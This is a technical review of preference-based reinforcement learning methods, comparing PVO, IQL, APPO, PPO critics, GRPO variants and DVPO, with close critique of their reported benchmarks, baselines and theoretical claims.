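LiRE, a method from Choi and colleagues, builds training data for the reward model by sorting segments into a ranked list, comparing each new segment with ones already in the list. Sorting 100 segments by binary search takes at most 573 comparisons and yields 4,950 ordered or tied pairs for training. PVO's value loss works with any $\hat r$, so PVO could use a reward model trained this way.

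The true-reward scores also show that success rate is a poor measure of agreement between value and reward, because agents with less accurate rewards sometimes succeeded more often. With 1,000 labels, PVO turned the dial 84% of the time, against 75% for IQL with the true rewards. With 500 labels, APPO pressed a button behind a wall 64% of the time, against 56% with the true rewards.

### Task by task

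Kang and Oh claim in their slides that PVO "consistently outperforms baseline methods". The table gives the success rate on each Meta-World task, averaged over the two label counts. The button tasks are Meta-World's button-press-topdown and button-press-topdown-wall.

| Task | PVO, replay | IQL, replay | APPO, replay | PVO, expert | IQL, expert | APPO, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 45 | 34 | 26 | 56 | 38 | 2 |
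| Dial-turn | 84 | 76 | 81 | 75 | 20 | 43 |
| Drawer-open | 100 | 99 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| Lever-pull | 95 | 86 | 76 | 68 | 74 | 11 |
| Sweep-into | 33 | 22 | 21 | 89 | 92 | 41 |
| Sweep | 91 | 95 | 22 | 98 | 99 | 2 |
| Button | 50 | 19 | 56 | 76 | 69 | 9 |
| Button with wall | 44 | 18 | 64 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

On the medium-replay data, PVO scored highest of the six methods in 10 of the 16 combinations of task and label count. APPO scored highest in three others, including the button task with a wall at 500 labels, where it scored 64.32 against PVO's 39.36. IQL was best in both sweep comparisons, and IPL was best in sweep-into with 1,000 labels.

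The claim fits the medium-expert data poorly. IQL scored higher than PVO in nine of the 16 combinations, lower in six, and the same in one. PVO's higher average comes almost entirely from dial-turn. Without that task, PVO averages 69.9 and IQL 68.9.

The DMControl results are mixed too. PVO did much better than IQL on cheetah-run, with returns of 465 and 500 for the two label counts against IQL's 300 and 358. IQL did better on walker-walk, with 927 and 931 against PVO's 792 and 895. The two were about equal on quadruped-walk.

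On the Meta-World data, choosing PVO over IQL risks little. IQL never beat PVO by more than 8.4 points in any combination, while PVO beat IQL by as much as 60. Kang and Oh describe this evenness across tasks as stability. But PVO varied more than IQL across repeated runs of the same task. Its standard deviation averaged 9.4 points on medium-replay and 9.9 on medium-expert, compared with 8.4 and 6.8 for IQL.

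APPO's collapse on the medium-expert data is harder to interpret. Kang and Oh ran APPO with the settings from their 2025 paper, which they had developed mainly on medium-replay data. APPO's pessimistic term raises the values of recorded actions, and two thirds of the medium-expert recordings come from random or half-random behaviour. A different level of pessimism might suit these data better.

Kang and Oh also ran Flow to Better, a 2024 method that generates improved trajectories and imitates them. With 1,000 labels on the medium-replay data, it scored 97.6% on drawer-open and 62.7% on sweep-into, where PVO scored 27.8%. It never succeeded on the other six tasks, although its return improved during training. Kang and Oh used its default hyperparameters and suspect that imitation fails when the data contain few good trajectories.

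### A baseline that moves

All the PVO scores come from the method's own developers, who also ran the IQL baseline, so it matters how well they tuned IQL. The APPO paper and the PVO paper both report IQL with a learned reward model on the same eight medium-replay tasks:

| | IQL average | APPO average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2026 paper | 56.3 | 55.0 |

APPO's scores are identical in the two papers, but IQL's average rose by 6.3 points, more than half of PVO's lead over it in 2026. This moved IQL from below APPO to slightly above it. On the button task with a wall, IQL's success rate rose from less than 1% to 14% with 500 labels and 22% with 1,000.

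One known change is $\beta$, which sets how strongly IQL's policy favours actions with a high advantage. The 2025 experiments used $\beta = 3$. In 2026, Kang and Oh tried 3 and 10 and chose 10, which PVO also uses. The dataset sizes may also have changed. The 2026 paper lists every medium-replay dataset at exactly three times the size in the 2025 paper, for example 2.4 million steps for box-close instead of 800,000. If the listed sizes are the ones actually used, APPO's unchanged scores come from smaller datasets than the PVO and IQL scores.

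The medium-expert results changed even more. With 1,000 labels on sweep-into, IQL scored 8.5% in 2025 and 95.0% in 2026, while APPO rose from 14.6% to 33.0%. On dial-turn, IQL stayed at about 26%. According to the published figures, the sweep-into dataset tripled in size between the two papers, while the dial-turn dataset stayed the same size. IQL's $\beta$ changed for both tasks, so one can't attribute the jump on sweep-into to tuning alone. The jump shows that changes in the experimental setup can affect scores far more than the choice between two methods.

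The extra tuning makes the 2026 comparison with IQL more convincing, since PVO would have led the 2025 baseline by nearly 18 points. Preference Transformer and IPL didn't get this tuning, but both build on IQL and might also gain from a higher $\beta$.

### Swapping only the loss

Unlike PVO, APPO is pessimistic and trains its policy and value function in turns. It also uses a different learning rate for the policy. If PVO does better, any of these differences could be the reason. Kang and Oh therefore took three offline algorithms that normally use a temporal-difference (TD) loss and replaced only that loss with the value alignment loss.

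The first was IQL, which the swap turns into PVO. The second, XQL, also learns $Q$ and $V$ separately but estimates the maximum of $Q$ differently. The third, TD3+BC, is an actor–critic method with an added term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The comparison covered all six versions on the eight medium-replay tasks with 1,000 labels and used interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

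The value alignment loss improved all three algorithms, and Kang and Oh describe the gains for XQL and TD3+BC as substantial. They show these results only in a chart. For IQL, the ordinary average at 1,000 labels rose from 58.8 to 69.1 with the swap.

These paired comparisons are the best evidence that the loss itself produces the gain, because both methods in each pair use the same data, kind of reward model, networks and method of extracting a policy. The gain also isn't specific to IQL, since the three algorithms estimate future value in different ways.

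However, replacing the TD loss with the value alignment loss may also increase the amount of data used in each update. A TD loss needs only single steps, while each term of the value alignment loss uses two segments, or 50 steps in total. The published settings give a batch size of 256 for both IQL and PVO. If that means 256 pairs for PVO, each of its updates uses 12,800 steps, compared with 256 for IQL. Both methods make the same number of updates, so PVO would process 50 times as much data. Training IQL on batches of the same segments, with its usual TD loss, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the larger batch.

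Kang and Oh also tested PVO with the fitted transition model that its theorem calls for and the practical version leaves out. The table gives the average success rates:

| Meta-World data | PVO | PVO with a transition model | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 500 labels | 66.2 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
| Replay, 1,000 labels | 69.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Expert, 500 labels | 68.1 | 68.5 | 57.8 |
| Expert, 1,000 labels | 73.0 | 71.2 | 67.8 |

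Each version of PVO won twice, and their scores never differed by more than about 2 points. The transition model is therefore unnecessary on these nearly deterministic tasks.

### Fewer labels and worse data

Kang and Oh also varied the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 on the medium-replay data for dial-turn. PVO learned the task with about 100 labels and performed almost as well as it did with more. But dial-turn is a task where using fewer labels does little harm. Preference Transformer, for instance, scored about 69% with either 500 or 1,000 labels.

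Adding labels had different effects on other tasks. Doubling them from 500 to 1,000 raised PVO's success rate on box-close from 31% to 59%, but lowered it from 57% to 43% on the button task without a wall and from 38% to 28% on sweep-into. More labels should improve the reward model, so these drops may be due to chance. The standard deviations for the button task were 13 and 19 points, with only five runs each.

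Kang and Oh also used dial-turn to test the effect of data quality. They combined trajectories from a random policy and from an expert trained on several tasks and goals, 600 in total, and varied the random share from none to all. Every method got worse as the random share grew, but PVO stayed ahead of IQL and APPO throughout. This supports the idea that PVO tolerates poor data, though the evidence comes from the same task that accounts for nearly all of its lead on medium-expert.

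### Do reward errors spread less?

Kang and Oh hypothesize that these gains occur because the value alignment loss smooths out reward errors that TD learning would spread. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis directly, because they measure success and return rather than errors in the value function.

A single update shows how the smoothing might work. Suppose the reward model overrates one step by 0.1 and everything else already fits. With $V$ held fixed and a separate $Q$-value for every step, a full TD correction raises $Q$ at that step by 0.1. The value alignment loss depends only on the 0.1 gap between two segments. Its gradient is the same size for all 50 steps, so closing the gap changes each $Q$-value by only 0.002, and the overrated action gains very little over its alternatives.

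But the loss would spread out a genuine reward of 0.1 just as much. Smoothing helps only if it removes more error than information, and further training on overlapping segments may restore some of both.

The average scores weakly support the hypothesis. Fewer labels should produce a worse reward model and so a larger advantage for PVO. PVO's lead over IQL was larger with 500 labels than with 1,000, at 12.3 points versus 10.4 on medium-replay and 10.3 versus 5.2 on medium-expert. The change on medium-replay is well within the noise between runs, and the change on medium-expert is not far outside it.

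One other possible explanation is the larger batches. Another is that the value alignment loss ignores the overall level of the values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward of 0.5 per step adds about 50 to every value in a long task, while two actions in the same state may differ by less than 1. A network trained with a TD loss has to learn both that common level and the small differences, which could make it less accurate even with perfect rewards.

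A direct test would add errors of known size to the simulator's true rewards, train IQL and PVO on both the exact and altered rewards, and compare their advantage estimates with the true advantages. The simulator can supply the true advantages by restarting from a recorded state, trying different actions and following the policy to the end. If the hypothesis is right, the two methods should be about equally accurate with exact rewards, and IQL should become less accurate than PVO as the errors grow. If PVO is already more accurate with exact rewards, reward errors can't be the whole explanation. Adding an error to a single step's reward would also show how much the values of earlier states change under each loss.

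A simpler test is whether PVO's values agree with the reward model better than IQL's do. One could take pairs of segments that neither method trained on, compute the difference in return that each value function implies, and compare it with the difference under the reward model. PVO minimises the gap between these two differences on its training data, but a higher success rate doesn't show that the gap is smaller on new segments.

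## PPO critics initialised from the reward model

In most of the methods so far, the policy learned only from the value function, so errors in the value function directly affected the policy's behaviour. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback, can also learn from the reward itself. Its value function, the critic, predicts the reward from the unfinished response, and the difference between the predicted and actual reward shows which responses went better than expected. The setting $\lambda$ largely determines how much harm a bad critic does.

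### From one score to a signal for every token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The reward model gives the finished response a single score, $R$. Every token before the last has a reward of zero, apart from a penalty that developers often add for drifting from the original model. Rewards are usually not discounted. The critic's output $V(s_t)$ estimates the final score, given the response so far.

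Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into an advantage for each token. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},$$

where $V$ is zero once the response has ended. Each $\delta_t$ is a TD error. If only the last token has a reward, the sum rearranges to

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}R \;-\; V(s_t).$$

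The first two terms are a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the actual score. At $\lambda = 1$ the later predictions drop out and the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is the change in the prediction from one token to the next. Using predictions in place of the outcome, called bootstrapping, usually makes the signal less noisy, because the final score also depends on all the random choices that follow.

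Suppose the critic predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 before the three tokens of a short response, which then scores 1. With $\lambda = 0$ the advantages are −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and with $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The first token therefore counts as worse than expected with $\lambda = 0$ but better than expected with $\lambda = 1$.

PPO then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

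This makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one round. The critic minimises its squared error against the target $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, which is the same weighted average of later predictions and the score.

If a critic is exactly right, then at every step before the final token, $V(s_t)$ equals the average of $V(s_{t+1})$ over the tokens the policy might write next. This is stepwise consistency for a reward that is zero everywhere except at the end.

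### How a copied critic shortens responses

Reward models and critics both turn text into a number, so developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this can ruin training when the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell too.

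The copied model had learned to score a response only at its end-of-sequence token. It tends to give unfinished text low scores, especially when the text is cut off early. A critic should predict how the response will turn out, but the copy in effect penalises it for being incomplete. Its predictions therefore rise as the response grows, even if the chance of success hasn't changed. Each rise is a positive $\delta_t$, and GAE adds them up. Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages. They ruled out the reward as the cause of the shrinking outputs because it came from an automatic program that checked only the final answer.

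They explain the last step only briefly: the policy comes to favour early tokens, so it writes less. A likely mechanism is that stopping replaces the critic's low predictions with a real score. For simplicity, suppose an answer is one token long and scores +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Early in a response, the copied critic predicts −0.8, rising by 0.001 per token. The model can answer now, with an expected score of −0.5, or reason for 1,000 more tokens first, with an expected score of 0.

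| | Advantage of answering now | Advantage of reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$ | about $20 \times 0.001 = 0.02$ |
| $\lambda = 1$ | $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$ | $0 + 0.8 = 0.8$ |

With $\lambda = 0.95$, which Yuan and colleagues describe as the usual default, the update favours answering at once, even though that gets a lower score. The same faulty critic does not cause this error at $\lambda = 1$, because the update compares both options by their real scores.

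### How the final reward fades

The formula for $\hat A_t$ gives the actual score a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ this weight halves about every 13.5 tokens.

| Tokens still to come | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999888$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.00004 | 0.89 |
| 8,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.41 |

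This fading would be harmless if the critic were accurate, because its predictions for later tokens would carry the same information as the reward. But the critic's training target fades in the same way. Early in a long response, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions for later tokens, so a biased critic learns mostly from its own predictions. In the three-step corridor used earlier to illustrate PEBBLE, the effect of a changed reward moved back one step per round. With $\lambda = 0.95$ it moves back about 20 tokens per round on average, so it would take roughly 400 rounds to cross 8,000 tokens, and the policy changes in every round.

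A critic trained this way can fit its target closely without predicting the actual score well. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tracked explained variance, the share of the variation in the target that the critic accounts for. With $\lambda = 0.99$ in the target, explained variance quickly approached 100% while training remained unstable. The critic was matching a target built from its own earlier output.

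### Value pretraining and a separate λ for the critic

Yuan and colleagues' method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), addresses each fault. It adds a value pretraining step before the main training, in which they freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the critic to predict each response's final score, with $\lambda = 1$. The critic's loss drops quickly at first, which they interpret as the critic learning the right range of values, and then declines slowly as it learns which tokens help. After pretraining, the outputs no longer collapsed.

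During the main training, the critic keeps $\lambda = 1$, so its target is always the actual score. The policy uses a separate $\lambda$, slightly below 1, to limit noise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise affects the critic less than the policy because regression averages it out.

They tested VC-PPO on Qwen2.5 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, using problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They mainly compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The reward was the checker's +1 or −1, so the experiments don't directly measure how well a critic tracks a reward model trained on preferences. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

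| Method | Critic's $\lambda$ | Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. The two were within a point of each other on tests of general science and programming. The paper's introduction gives the improvement over ordinary PPO as 5.6 to 49.0, but that compares a baseline with a short token limit to a result with a long one. With the short limit for both, the score still rose from 5.6 to 41.9.

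After 100 steps of the main training, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining run overfitted.

The evidence for using separate $\lambda$s for the policy and the critic is less clear. A run labelled as lacking separate $\lambda$s scored 29.4, and its AIME and science results are identical to those of the run with $\lambda = 1$ for both. If the two runs used the same setting, the test shows that the policy benefits from a $\lambda$ below 1, but not what happens when a pretrained critic goes back to $\lambda = 0.95$.

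*VAPO* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, ties the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the response, $\ell$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}.$$

At the first token of a long response, the final score then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length, which is about 14% when $\alpha = 0.5$. The full VAPO method scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, more than 10 points above DAPO, a leading method without a critic. VAPO also changed PPO's clipping, sampled several responses per prompt and added a loss that trains the model to imitate correct ones, so the gain can't be attributed to the critic alone.

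### When a wrong critic biases the policy

At $\lambda = 1$, the critic serves only as a baseline, a number subtracted from the score. A baseline $b(s)$ that doesn't depend on the chosen token has no effect on the expected policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so their changes must sum to zero. Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and A leads to a score of 1 and B to 0. The table shows how much one sample changes the network's raw output for A (its logit), before multiplying by the learning rate.

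| Baseline | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

The correct baseline, 0.5, removes all the noise. A baseline of 10 is far too high and makes individual updates vary widely, but they still favour A by the same amount on average.

Bootstrapping removes this protection because the later predictions $V(s_{t+k})$ depend on the token just chosen. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 for the rest of the response after A and 0.6 after B. At $\lambda = 0.95$, with 25 tokens left, the real score has a weight of 0.28. The estimated return is then 0.42 for A and 0.43 for B, so the expected update favours the wrong token. This error grows with the length of the response, and collecting more samples doesn't remove it. Some methods drop the final score altogether and train the policy on a frozen value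 model.

Yuan and colleagues claim that one can use any value function without adding bias, even when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1. Their derivation correctly removes the current prediction, $V(s_t)$, but leaves the later ones in place. Qi and colleagues and *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) both say that errors in these later predictions bias the advantage. The collapse that Yuan and colleagues diagnosed is also hard to explain if a wrong critic can't bias the policy.

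Accepting some bias may still be worthwhile. VC-PPO did best with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.99, where the final score has little effect on the early tokens of a long response, so those tokens depended almost entirely on a pretrained critic. In a small test by Qi and colleagues, the original critic predicted values outside the possible range of scores, 0 to 1, and training with a $\lambda$ of 0.99 was unstable until they restricted the critic's predictions to that range.

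### Doing without a critic

GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If one response out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, every token of the successful response gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token of the others gets −0.58. The mean includes the response's own score, so it isn't strictly independent of the chosen tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues show that, before division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the advantage by a constant, $(K-1)/K$ for a group of $K$. The division changes how much weight each prompt gets, and some versions leave it out.

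GRPO has no critic, so it has no value function that can drift away from the reward. It also requires less storage and training, since a PPO critic is usually about as large as the policy, "a substantial memory burden" according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). But GRPO can't separate good steps from bad ones within the same response. A group whose scores are all equal provides no learning signal, and no group is complete until its slowest response finishes.

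A critic can also be worse than no critic. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variance in the actual scores the critic explained as a language model learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For about the first 150 steps, the critic's predictions were less accurate than a constant. Training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand made learning faster and steadier. In another puzzle game, FrozenLake, adding random noise to a trained critic's predictions lowered the success rate, and enough noise made it collapse.

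EVPO uses the critic for a group of responses only when its explained variance is positive, and otherwise uses the group's mean score. The table gives the best success rate on validation prompts.

| | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31% | 16% | 60% |
| FrozenLake | 61% | 23% | 68% |
| Web shopping | 25% | 14% | 30% |
| Mathematics | 37% | 38% | 42% |

PPO did better than GRPO on the three tasks with many decisions in sequence and about equally well on mathematics, where the model writes one answer. Pan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the critic's errors, the switch never gives noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines. That guarantee covers noise at each step and doesn't by itself ensure a better final policy.

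### Critics that reason before they predict

Using a larger network may not make a critic much more accurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. The larger ones were hardly more accurate, and results varied a lot between runs. They argue that judging an unfinished solution can take more steps of computation than a network performs in a single pass. Their generative critic therefore writes out its reasoning before giving the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10.

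This critic improved with size. When picking the most promising of eight possible next steps, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. It also needed training on the particular policy. GPT-5, prompted for the same task, had more than twice the critic's squared error, probably because it lacked good information about what the smaller model could solve.

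Better predictions improved the policy modestly. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from two of the six, and GRPO was ahead on AIME 2025. Each round took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. The reward again came from checking answers.

### Critics with privileged information

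Venkatraman and colleagues make values easier for the critic to predict by giving it information that the policy doesn't have, such as the solution to the problem. At $\lambda = 1$ this adds no bias as long as the information is independent of the token being judged, given the text before it. A reference answer meets this condition, as do other responses to the same prompt and their scores, but the rest of the response being judged does not.

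They trained 4-billion-parameter models on reasoning puzzles, program prediction and Sudoku, and compared the rewards during training. The privileged critic did best in every setting. The difference was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic did worse than the group mean. An ordinary critic has to compute much of the solution to evaluate a half-filled grid, but the privileged critic has access to the solution.

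Tasks where people's preferences supply the reward often have no reference answer. The program-prediction test is more relevant to these tasks because its critic was given only three other responses and their scores. This critic did better than both the group mean and the ordinary critic. Venkatraman and colleagues gave each method the same number of responses, so the comparison with the group mean doesn't account for the extra computation needed to run a critic.

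The main tests used $\lambda = 1$, but lowering the policy's $\lambda$ to 0.999888 clearly improved both kinds of critic on the reasoning puzzles. Earlier comparisons of $\lambda = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.95$ would not have shown this, because the weight on the final score decays far faster at 0.95.

Qi and colleagues also tried privileged critics, which see the answer. In a small test, these critics sped up learning, but performance on new problems peaked earlier and then declined. Without privileged information, their method still beat a version of GRPO on a larger set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Both used the same total number of responses, but their method sampled one per prompt and the GRPO version sampled 16. They saw no benefit from training the critic first in the small test, though they trained it first for 15 rounds in the larger tests.

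### A preference model as critic for images

Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise step by step, so their critics also have to score unfinished work. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained them with PPO and a critic built from the diffusion model itself. As in VC-PPO, a moderate amount of value pretraining worked best. On GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image contains what the prompt describes, the older of their two models scored 0.542 without pretraining, 0.639 after 15 rounds and 0.593 after 100.

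One experiment used HPSv2.1, a reward model learned from human preferences, as the reward and also tried initialising the critic from it. The table gives the final reward.

| Method | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|
| PPO, critic from the diffusion model | 0.391 |
| GRPO, no critic | 0.378 |
| PPO, critic from BLIP, a general image-and-text model | 0.361 |
| PPO, critic from the reward model | 0.350 |

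The reward model made a worse critic than BLIP, even though the reward was its own score. Liang and colleagues point out that the image-based critics had to score blurry reconstructions of unfinished images, which are unlike their usual inputs. The critic initialised from the diffusion model took the noisy intermediate states directly as input. It also had a different architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of starting from a reward model.

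A higher score here does not necessarily mean better images. Liang and colleagues report that training on preference rewards often made images converge on a few styles and colours that the reward model scored highly.

### Batch size and the cost of a critic

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs and found that the better choice depends on the number of responses in each update, the batch size $B$. They approximate how well an update lines up with the true policy gradient by

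$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where 1 is perfect. The alignment $c$ is below 1 if the method is biased in direction, and $\nu$ measures noise. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 responses, PPO's updates score 0.57 and GRPO's 0.30. The two are level at 1,500 responses, and beyond that GRPO is ahead, because a larger batch reduces noise but leaves bias as it was.

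The training runs broadly fit this account. Wei and colleagues used VAPO's formula for $\lambda$ to vary how heavily PPO bootstrapped. At the largest batch size, GRPO was ahead of PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ in six of seven settings. With that $\alpha$, the final score has almost no weight at the first token of a long response. When PPO bootstrapped less, GRPO overtook it only in three short control tasks. In the other settings, the two ended level or PPO stayed ahead. In a simulated running task, alignment also fell more with heavy bootstrapping as training went on.

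For language models, critics saved computation at small budgets. On tasks carried out in a computer terminal, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, all the methods performed about equally, and GRPO needed 18–29% less computation. The results on terminal tasks come from one training run per setting, and their PPO critics also had privileged information, including the tests used for grading.

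## Frozen value models used in place of the reward

An inaccurate critic does limited damage as long as every update uses the real score. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic supplies only a baseline, and its errors cancel on average. Shan and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer value models to process reward models, which score each step of a solution and are easy for policies to exploit. Developers lose this protection if they drop the score and train the policy on the value model's output alone.

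In the earlier example, token A leads to a score of 1 and token B to a score of 0, but the critic predicts 0.2 after A and 0.6 after B. With the real scores, the average update raised A's logit by 0.25. With the critic's predictions as the objective, it lowers the logit by 0.1, and further training keeps making B more likely. Good average accuracy on old responses does little to prevent this, because training makes whatever the value model overrates more common.

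### Decoupled Value Policy Optimization

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO). DVPO fits a value model, freezes it, and then trains only the policy, instead of fitting a critic while the policy keeps changing.

This "global value model" estimates $Q_\phi(\tau, s, a)$, the expected final score after token $a$ in state $s$. The extra input $\tau$ is a sample of questions and answers from the policy in question. It should show how that policy behaves, so that one network can estimate values for many policies. The loss is the squared TD error without discounting,

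$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(\tau,s,a) - r - Q_\phi(\tau,s',a')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and token in the recorded response, and the reward $r$ is zero before the last token. Because $a'$ comes from the data and not from the policy in training, $Q_\phi$ learns how responses turn out when the models that wrote the data finish them.

The data were numerically scored responses from several language models. Huang and colleagues also tried scoring preferred responses +1 and rejected ones −1. The resulting model rated the better of two responses higher 68% of the time, compared with 65% when trained on scores from a reward model.

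To train the policy, DVPO samples a response and uses $\hat A_t = Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, a_t)$ as each token's advantage in PPO's clipped objective. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks where another language model judges the responses. The starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

| | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
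|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6 | 34.4 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| PPO | 36.3 | 35.0 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| GRPO | 34.1 | 35.2 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 32.6 | 40.3 | 16.3 | 26.8 |
| DVPO | 39.2 | 42.6 | 24.7 | 27.4 |

DVPO leads in every column, but the published scores don't include any measure of variation between runs. On a weaker Llama 3 8B that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, DVPO and PPO scored almost the same on Arena-Hard (11.8 and 11.7). For the models in the table, the value model learned from an existing reward model's scores, so DVPO still depended on a reward model at an earlier stage.

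DVPO uses less memory and time than PPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DVPO used 60 GB of memory per GPU and took 48 seconds per step, while PPO used 79 GB and took 70 seconds. GRPO used 64 GB and took 58 seconds.

Huang and colleagues also report that their value model ranked 68% of response pairs correctly, compared with 61% for the critic from a finished PPO run. But a PPO critic learns to predict the scores of its own policy's responses, and other models wrote the test responses. Ranking finished responses is also a weak test of the mid-response values that DVPO uses as advantages.

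One published example, which shows the value of each token in two answers to a question that wrongly calls Beijing an island, gives some reason for doubt. Both answers begin with the same four tokens, which spell "Beijing is", yet the token "is" has a value of −0.26 in one answer and −0.62 in the other. For any one policy, the same unfinished text has only one value. A different sample $\tau$ for each answer could explain the discrepancy, but then the discrepancy would have nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

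### The equivalence argument

Huang and colleagues argue that fitting a critic to a fixed reward model adds no information, because no new preferences are collected while the policy trains. They conclude that a reward model followed by a critic is "informationally equivalent" to a value model pretrained on the same data.

The critic can't learn anything about people's preferences that the reward model lacks. But the value of an unfinished response also depends on how the policy will finish it, and the preference data contain nothing about a policy that doesn't exist yet. An ordinary critic gets this information from new responses written by the current policy, which the reward model can score because it can score responses from any policy.

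Their formal result assumes the point at issue. It supposes that the values derived from the reward model and the pretrained values both lie within $\epsilon_Q$ of $Q^\pi$, the true values for the current policy. The two then differ by at most $2\epsilon_Q$, so they lead to similar updates. But whether a frozen model stays close to $Q^\pi$ while $\pi$ changes is exactly what needs proving. In the proof, the values derived from the reward model $R$ solve

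$$\tilde Q^R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\tilde Q^R(s',a')\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, so the solution changes with every update. The pretrained values don't.

Suppose a model can open a proof in two ways. The direct opening always leads to a score of 0.6. The clever opening leads to 1 if the model then checks a special case and to 0 if it doesn't, and the models that generated the data checked it 20% of the time. For those models, the correct values of the two openings are 0.6 and 0.2. Training a policy on these frozen values teaches it to check the special case, because the value after checking is 1. But it also makes the clever opening rarer, because the value of that opening stays at 0.2, so the policy ends up scoring 0.6 when it could have scored 1. An up-to-date critic would assign the clever opening a higher value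 than the direct one once the policy checked the special case more than 60% of the time, provided that the policy still sometimes tried that opening.

The reward model is correct throughout this example, and the frozen values are exact for the policies in the data. But for a policy that always checks the special case, they imply a reward of $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$ for the clever opening. A similar false penalty in the PEBBLE corridor disappeared as training corrected the value function, but this one persists because the value function is frozen.

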